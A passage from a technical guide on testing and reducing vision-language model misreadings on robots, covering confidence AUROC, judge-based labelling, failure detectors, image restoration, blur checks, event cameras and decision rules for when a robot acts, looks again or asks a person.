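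### Testing whether confidence predicts errors

A VLM's confidence is useful if its wrong readings tend to have lower confidence than its correct ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong reading has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Confidence can separate wrong readings from correct ones well even if the percentages are far too high, as they were on RoboVista.

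The labelled frames make it easy to test whether low confidence predicts errors. The test uses the confidence that the model outputs when prompted about each reported object, and also the probability of the word if the software provides it. It compares the error rate before and after the least confident readings are removed. In the counting example, 80 of the 950 reported objects were wrong. If the least confident fifth contains 40 of those errors, rather than the 16 or so expected by chance, removing it leaves 40 errors in 760 and lowers the error rate from 8.4% to 5.3%.

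Small samples limit what this can show. With 12 errors in 200 answers, a measured AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of about 0.16 either way. Calibration error is even harder to measure. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves that the smallest calibration error a test can reliably detect shrinks only with the cube root of the number of labelled answers. For this sample, Wang's formula gives a limit of roughly 7 percentage points, so a measured calibration error of 5 points could be due to chance. Wang also proves that a model's own assessments can't establish its calibration without correct labels, however many times the model is asked.

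Labelling mistakes can make a good signal look poor. *SpecLook* gives each answer a reliability score, and that score's AUROC on POPE rose from about 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers graded the same answers against the corrected labels.

With an open model, the team can also read *internal signals*, which are numbers from inside the network, such as the amount of attention from a word to the image tokens. *Robustness of Internal Signals* used captions of web photographs to test five of these signals and two based on output probabilities. It compared them with a rule that ignores the picture and treats objects as more doubtful the later they appear in the caption. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, this rule had an AUROC of 0.83, as good as the best of the seven signals. On Qwen3-VL, the best signal reached 0.79 and the rule 0.74. A signal is worth using only if it beats word position on the team's own frames.

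The study then changed the conditions, and a robot team can repeat the same checks:

- *A blank picture.* The researchers kept the original caption and replaced the photograph with a grey image. A signal that depends on the picture should stop working. The two attention signals hardly changed for LLaVA-1.5-13B, while the output probabilities fell to chance or below.
- *A different order.* They asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious things first. Hallucinations then came earlier in the caption, and the attention signals fell to nearly chance for the same model.
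- *Signals combined.* A simple statistical model that used word position and all seven signals had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for position alone.

The second check matters most for robots, because you may well prompt a robot's model to list graspable objects first or to list objects in no particular order. The study used small open models and no robot images, so its numbers may not apply to your robot, but the checks still apply.

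Other results suggest testing signals on one's own images instead of relying on published figures. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations beat plain output confidence in only 7 of 12 comparisons. In *VIB-Probe* (2026), the performance of a similar classifier fell by 32.4% on a different dataset. Internal activations do seem to contain extra information, though. *CLOSE* (2026) asked models how likely each object was to be present and grouped objects with similar answers. Within a group, the model's own probability separated real objects from hallucinated ones with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.77. Adding the activations raised this to between 0.65 and 0.86.

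Another option, which also works with closed models, is to ask again about a blurred, cropped or darkened copy of the picture. Prakash and colleagues found that these repeats helped identify what kind of error the model had made. But when they combined the results with confidence in three simple ways, the combined scores separated right answers from wrong ones less well than confidence alone. For Qwen3-VL, AUROC was 0.81 with confidence alone and 0.73 with the best combination. A formula fitted to labelled frames might do better, but they didn't test one.

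### What spoils the test

Removing bad frames is the easiest mistake to make, because it feels like tidying up. The robot will still have to work with frames like those, so removing them makes the measured error rate too low. If 40 of the 200 frames are blurred, and those 40 include 8 of the 12 frames with hallucinations, dropping them lowers the rate from 6% to 2.5%.

Using a VLM as the only judge saves days of labelling, but the judge may make the same mistakes as the model under test. *InstructVLA* (2025) had GPT-4o annotate 100 robot examples from three images each, and GPT-4o did noticeably worse than people. A safer approach is to let a VLM choose what people should check. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) used Anthropic's Opus 5 this way to look for wrong object labels in 207 segments of simulated robot recordings. Because Opus 5 can misidentify objects too,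 the paper based its accuracy figure on a manual review of 50 random segments, which agreed with the label in 48. With a sample that small, the true share of correct labels could be anywhere from about 87% to 99%.

People also need to check some answers that the judge passes. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) points out that an automatic judge can mistake failures for successes, making the system look safer than it is. Its remedy is to give every real failure some chance of a human check. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 2,000 readings, and people confirm 70 of those as errors. They also check 200 random readings from the 1,900 that the judge passed and find 4 errors, or 2%. That implies about 38 errors among the 1,900, so the estimated error rate is 108 in 2,000, or 5.4%, instead of the 3.5% from counting only the flagged errors.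 *Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops a formal version of this approach, which uses many judged answers and a small set with human labels to test whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit.

Tuning the prompt on the test frames also makes the measured error rate too low. If a team tries 20 prompts that all have a true error rate of 6%, the best result on 200 frames could be about 3% by chance. The effect is somewhat smaller in practice because all the prompts are tested on the same frames. To avoid this, the team can set aside some frames for tuning and leave them out of the reported results. The frames should be split by episode, since two frames from the same episode may be nearly identical.

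The company behind a closed model may update it without notice, and the measured error rate may then be wrong for the model the robot now uses. To catch this, the team can keep 100 labelled frames, run them again every week and compare the answers one by one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a careful version of this test for text models. The researchers first compare a model with itself to measure how much the answers vary without an update, and they decide in advance how large a change would matter. They also include a change with a known effect to check that the test can detect it. For a robot, that could be the same 100 frames with blur added.

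## Reducing errors and deciding which readings to act on

Once a team knows how often its robot misreads scenes, it can try to reduce those errors and decide which readings the robot may act on alone. The largest measured gain in naming objects on a robot came from training a VLM on the robot's own pictures. Cropping and repairing pictures have helped less and sometimes make readings worse. Event cameras, which are sensors for dark or fast scenes, have impressive results, but those results count completed robot tasks rather than correctly named objects. All of these methods leave some errors, so how far to trust a reading depends on what happens when it is wrong.

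### How well VLMs judge a robot's work

A robot that notices its own failures can look again and retry, and many systems use a VLM to detect those failures. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 VLM-based detectors on 2,197 attempts by robot arms from 14 public sources. Each detector received the instruction and a recording, and answered whether the attempt had succeeded. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on failures and its accuracy on successes, so a detector that always gives the same answer scores 0.50.

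The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, which means it misjudged roughly one attempt in four. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.75 and GPT-4o scored 0.69. Scores depended heavily on what the detector had to see. Gemma reached 0.95 on one set of attempts, but no detector passed 0.60 on a set of assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully in its hole. The researchers informally reviewed the errors and found that detectors mostly caught a robot handling the wrong object but mostly missed a gripper that had closed on nothing. This suggests that detectors are better at identifying objects than at reading their states.

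When the evidence was ambiguous, the detectors tended to answer that the attempt had succeeded. Gemma's written reasoning about one failed stack ended with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another case, one camera view seemed to show grapes between the gripper's jaws, while two others showed them still on the table. Gemma received all three views and answered that the robot had succeeded. Its reasoning was longer on average for wrong answers than for right ones (1,868 characters against 1,464), so too little reasoning doesn't explain the errors.

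It is probably safer to ask about something visible, such as "are the grapes on the table?", and to ask it separately for each view. Some questions don't need a picture. For example, a sensor that measures how far the gripper has closed can usually show whether it is holding anything.

### Cropping to the part that matters

Navasardyan and colleagues also tried cropping the fixed cameras' images before the detector judged them. A VLM looked at four frames and the instruction and drew a box around the region needed to answer the question, and software cropped the images to that box. With Gemini as both the VLM and the detector, balanced accuracy rose by 2.3 points, from 0.773 to 0.797. Most of the changes cancelled out, since cropping corrected 223 answers but made 160 correct ones wrong.

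The gain was 10.7 points on a set of simulated attempts, but the score fell by 4.5 points on a set of real bin-picking attempts. With Gemma as the detector, the full frame scored 0.768, the crop scored 0.787, and the full frame with everything outside the box blacked out scored 0.784. Blacking out the surroundings adds no detail, so much of the benefit may come from removing distractions, though differences this small could be chance.

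A crop of a scene image suits a question about one object. It is a bad basis for listing the objects in the scene, because the list will omit everything outside the crop.

### Training on robot images

The library robot is the clearest success, since training Qwen2.5 on the robot's own shelf pictures more than doubled the model's score at identifying books. The robot kept working in the same library, which is the ideal case for this method.

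Training on pictures from many robots has given less consistent results. In the Robo2VLM experiments, Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.6 on 50,000 questions, which raised its accuracy at judging whether a robot had completed its task from 48% to 68%. But the trained model scored only 19% on the direction from gripper to object, about the same as chance. With 10,000 training questions, it did worse on some types of question than before training. Using a better base model can also help more than training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had no robot training, but when prompted to reason step by step, it scored 90% on whether an object was within reach, compared with 80% for the trained LLaVA.

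FailBench contains a stronger warning. All five of its specialised failure detectors scored below the general models from which their developers had trained them:

| Specialised detector | Its score | Its base model's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

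Guardian's near tie depends on two sets of attempts from its own developers. On the other 11 sets, it scored 0.596 and its base model scored 0.639. Training can therefore raise scores on familiar material and lower them elsewhere. A team that trains a model should compare it with its base model in a room that supplied no training images.

If the robot only has to recognise a few dozen known objects, a few example pictures of each may be enough. They were nearly enough for CLIP to recognise assistive devices filmed alone, but not in clutter.

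### Repairing damaged pictures

Restoration software tries to turn a blurred or noisy picture into a clean one before the VLM receives it. Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured the effect on the VLM's answers directly. On questions that require reading text in photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B got 77.9% right with clean pictures. With damaged ones it scored:

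| Damage | Without restoration | With restoration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motion blur | 61.4% | 70.3% |
| Noise | 65.5% | 69.3% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 54.2% | 53.9% |

Restoration recovered about half of the loss from motion blur, a third of the loss from noise and none of the loss from poor focus. On a broader perception test that includes recognising objects, it recovered almost nine-tenths of Qwen's loss from motion blur, but only a third of LLaVA-1.5's.

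Some of the other results seem to come from faults in the test. Qwen scored 0.00% on the picture questions in a science quiz when it was given restored pictures, whatever the original damage, which is worse than guessing. The encouraging figures come from the same experiment, so they deserve some caution too.

*CLEAR* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit. On a test with damaged pictures, restoration software raised the score of a model named Bagel from 61.6 to 65.1. The paper's own method, which trains Bagel to generate a cleaned-up version of the picture internally only when that seems useful, reached 67.1. The trained model did this for about 5% of lightly damaged pictures and 36% of heavily damaged ones. The training raised scores by 5.4 points on heavily damaged pictures, but also by 3.4 points on clean ones, so only about 2 points of the gain came from extra resistance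 to damage. Training Bagel to reason in words alone made no difference (60.0 against 60.2).

The most striking restoration result comes from *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues, 2026), which tested robot policies in simulation. When black lines covered half of each picture, the success rate of the policy π0.5 fell from 90% to 2%, and restoration brought it back to 87%. But when the pictures were noisy, restoration lowered success from 87% to 79%. Restoring uncorrupted pictures also lowered the success rate of a smaller policy, SmolVLA, from 58% to 47% on one set of tasks.

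The main danger of restoration is that it can add objects that are no longer there. In one test, restoration raised π0.5's success from 65% to 89% when a black square covered the middle of the picture. The picture contained no information about what was behind the square, so the software filled the gap with what it had learned from recordings of the same ten simulated tasks, where its guess is nearly always right. In a real kitchen, it could add a mug that somebody removed an hour ago, and the VLM would report the mug because the restored picture shows one.

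A robot should therefore keep the original frame and use restoration only when a frame fails a quality check. If an object appears only in the restored version, the robot should look again.

### Event cameras

An event camera has no exposure time in the usual sense. Each pixel records the moment its brightness changes, to within microseconds, so fast movement causes far less blur and dim scenes still produce a signal. Zhai and colleagues used a wrist camera that records both kinds of data. They tried drawing the events over the ordinary picture, and also feeding them into the image encoder through a small trained network. These are the scores for picking up an object and placing it in a cup:

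| Condition | Ordinary picture | Events drawn on top | Trained network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 lux | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| 20 lux | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| 300 ms exposure | 40% | 90% | 85% |
| 1,000 ms exposure | 0% | 20% | 25% |

Each score comes from only ten object positions. Software that brightens ordinary pictures reached 80% at 30 lux but only 10% at 20 lux, so the event camera's big advantage was in near darkness. For a robot that works indoors, a lamp is probably a better first purchase than an event camera.

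These are all policy scores, so they don't show whether a VLM would name more objects correctly. Event data may not help with that, because it carries little information about colour, which may be the best clue for telling dish soap from lime juice. On a task that required sorting by colour, the robot often put objects in the wrong cup when the ordinary picture was poor. Events also didn't help when the object in the gripper blocked the camera.

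### Holding still before taking the picture

Stopping the arm or the wheels removes the blur caused by the robot's own movement. It takes perhaps half a second and needs no training or new hardware. No published test appears to compare a VLM's readings from a moving robot with its readings from the same robot at rest. The gain can be estimated only roughly, from the loss of about 7 points that the InternVL3.5 models showed under strong artificial blur.

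The nearest physical evidence comes from an object detector. Peng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LOVON*, had a legged robot walk towards a backpack, a chair or a person at 0.3 to 0.7 m/s. The target stayed in view, but the detector missed it in many frames. Their software scores each frame for sharpness and replaces a blurred one with the last sharp one. For every pixel, it computes

L = left + right + above + below − 4 × centre

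from the brightness of the pixel and its four neighbours. Sharp edges produce large positive and negative values of L, so a low variance of L across the picture suggests blur. It can also mean a blank wall, and noise raises the variance, so the threshold needs setting on the robot's own frames. Reusing the last sharp frame is fine for following a chair. For a scene reading it is riskier, because someone may have put down a knife since then.

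A robot can also use what it knows about its own motion to decide which frames to skip. *Amortized Object and Scene Perception for Long-term Robot Manipulation* (2019) describes a system that checks frames for sharpness, and also tracks the camera's position and skips frames taken during large movements.

### When a reported knife is real

Suppose a robot wipes kitchen counters and must not sweep a knife onto the floor. In this invented example, 5% of scenes contain a knife. On good pictures, the VLM reports 95% of the knives (its recall) and wrongly reports one in 2% of the scenes without a knife (its false alarm rate). On poor pictures the figures are 85% and 5%. Over 10,000 scenes:

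| | Good pictures | Poor pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knives reported, of 500 | 475 | 425 |
| False alarms, in 9,500 scenes | 190 | 475 |
| Chance that a reported knife is real | 475 of 665 (71%) | 425 of 900 (47%) |
| Chance of a knife in a scene reported clear | 25 of 9,335 (0.27%) | 75 of 9,100 (0.82%) |

A model that finds 95% of knives is still wrong in 29% of its knife reports, because scenes without knives are much more common. Its "clear" readings are wrong far less often, but mostly because knives are rare. A robot that always answered "clear" without looking would be wrong in only 5% of scenes.

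The same model does much worse while somebody is cooking. If 40% of scenes contain a knife, 3.3% of the scenes the model reports as clear will still contain one when the pictures are good, and 9.5% when they are poor. So the rules for a busy kitchen shouldn't be based on an error rate measured on tidy counters.

How often the robot overlooks a knife also depends on how many scenes it checks. A robot that checks 50 counters a day takes 200 days to get through 10,000 scenes. If 5% of those scenes contain a knife, it would overlook one about every eight days with good pictures and about every three days with poor ones.

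### How errors add up over a scene

Suppose a reading lists five objects, each name is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent. All five names are then right in 77% of scenes (0.95⁵). At 85% per object, the figure falls to 44%. A task that involves only a mug and a shelf needs two correct names, and both are right in 90% of scenes at 95% per object, or 72% at 85%. So it makes sense to check the objects that a task depends on and ignore mistakes elsewhere in the list, unless one of the other objects could get in the way.

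Real errors tend to occur together, because one blurred frame can make every name in it wrong. Suppose 90% of frames are sharp, with each name right 99% of the time, and 10% are blurred, with each name right 59% of the time. The average accuracy per name is still 95%, but all five names are right in 86% of scenes, compared with 77% if errors were independent. If the robot rejects the blurred frames and retakes them until they are sharp, it gets all five names right in about 95% of scenes.

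A second look helps less when its errors are correlated with those of the first. If a model misses 5% of knives at random, two independent looks together miss only 0.25%. But if a cloth or a pan hides 4% of the knives from the camera, and the model misses about 1% of the rest by chance, a second look from the same place still misses the hidden 4%.

Combining different models' answers helped only slightly on FailBench. A majority vote of its three strongest detectors scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone. Independent errors would have given 0.81 or 0.82, so the detectors probably make some of the same mistakes.

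A second look at a scene helps more when it comes from a different viewpoint. In *SaPaVe* (2026), a policy with a movable head camera succeeded in 75% of trials on tasks that included hidden and out-of-view objects, compared with 52% for a fixed head camera with wrist cameras. *Vision in Action* (2025) reports a 45% advantage in success rate for a movable head camera over wrist and fixed chest cameras. Both papers measured how often the robot completed its task, not how accurately it identified objects.

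### Why "nothing else is there" deserves least trust

If the model reports a cup that isn't there, the robot usually wastes one attempt. Missing an object can be more serious because it can make a sensible task unsafe. For example, the robot might slide a kettle back into a half-hidden mug that the model missed. Later steps are unlikely to catch the error, since a text-only filter like AutoRT's receives no information about the missed object.

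A close-up can test whether there is a cup by the sink, but confirming that nothing else is there means checking the whole counter for every kind of object, including ones nobody thought to ask about. VLMs are often worse at this. For example, Gemma's lists of blocks were mostly correct but left out most of the blocks in the largest scenes.

Models are more likely to make the opposite mistake, inventing an object, when a task requires one that isn't there. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gave language models household tasks and a written list of the objects in a simulated home. When the list came from an unrelated scene instead, the share of objects in GPT-4o's plans that weren't on the list rose from 1% to 37%. Plans without invented objects weren't always sensible either. One model was asked to turn on a washing machine that wasn't there and turned on the shower instead.

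Most of these tests used text, so the errors came from planning rather than vision. A small test with pictures found the same problem. When the task mentioned an absent object, Gemma 3 included that object in 37% of cases when given only a picture, 33% when given only a text list and 24% when given both.

A robot should therefore read the scene before the model receives any task. Ordinary software can then reject a task that names something missing from the reading. That step wouldn't catch the shower, so the robot also needs to check that the plan still does what the person asked.

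### Accepting a reading, looking again or asking a person

Another check is worth making when

chance that the reading is wrong × cost of acting on it > cost of the check

Suppose a failed grasp wastes 30 seconds and asking a person takes a minute. If a reported mug is absent 10% of the time, trying to grasp it wastes 3 seconds on average, so the robot should try without asking. Suppose also that knocking a knife onto the floor is as bad as losing ten hours of work. If wiping a counter reported as clear has a 0.27% chance of doing that, the average loss is equivalent to about 1.6 minutes, and at 0.82% it is about 5 minutes. Asking is worthwhile in both cases, provided the person actually checks the counter. Taking a second view for ten seconds is better than asking if it would find most of the missed knives.

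Injuries don't fit into this sum. Around people, a robot needs limits on speed and force that work even when every reading is wrong.

Before any of these checks, the robot should retake a frame that is too dark or blurred, or in which the object covers too few pixels. After that, reasonable starting rules for a home or laboratory robot would be:

| Reading | Enough to act on | If that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
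| "There is a mug by the sink" | A separate search finds it in that spot | Move closer and look once more, then drop the task |
| "The drawer is open" | A second view or a sensor agrees | Test it gently with the arm |
| "This bottle is dish soap", before pouring | A close-up shows a readable label, or a barcode matches | Ask a person |
| "There is a knife" | One report, until a closer look rules it out | Ask a person to move it or confirm |
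| "Nothing else is on the counter" | The movement would be harmless if something were there | Ask about each hazard by name from two positions, then ask a person |

When a robot looks twice for a hazard such as a knife, one positive report should be enough to stop the robot. This finds more hazards but can nearly double the false alarms. For an object the robot needs to use, such as a mug, both looks should agree that it is there. This reduces hallucinations but causes the robot to miss more objects.

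The model's stated confidence shouldn't replace any of these checks until the team has tested on its own frames that low confidence predicts errors.

### The case against too much caution

A robot can avoid nearly every bad action by refusing to act. Similarly, RoboFAC-7B labelled 58 of 60 attempts as failures in one FailBench set where half had succeeded. It caught all 30 real failures but also mislabelled 28 of the 30 successes, so its labels barely helped to tell the two apart.

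False alarms also become more common as the list of hazards grows. If the robot checks for 20 hazards and each has an independent 2% false alarm rate, about a third of harmless scenes will set off at least one alarm. At 5%, almost two-thirds will. People who have to respond to alarms that often will probably start approving requests without looking, and then the human check adds delay but very little safety. A short list of hazards that could cause serious harm is likely to protect people better than a long one.

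Taking extra looks carries some risk, because moving a wrist camera around a crowded counter can knock over the glass the robot is looking for. Leaving a job undone can also cause harm, for example when a spill stays on the kitchen floor.

The team can use its records to relax the rules over time. If people agreed with the robot on 99 of its last 100 questions about mugs, it can stop asking about mugs. Knives need far more evidence. If people check 100 counters that the robot reported clear and find no knives, the share of such counters that still have a knife is probably below 3%, but that limit is about ten times the 0.27% in the example.
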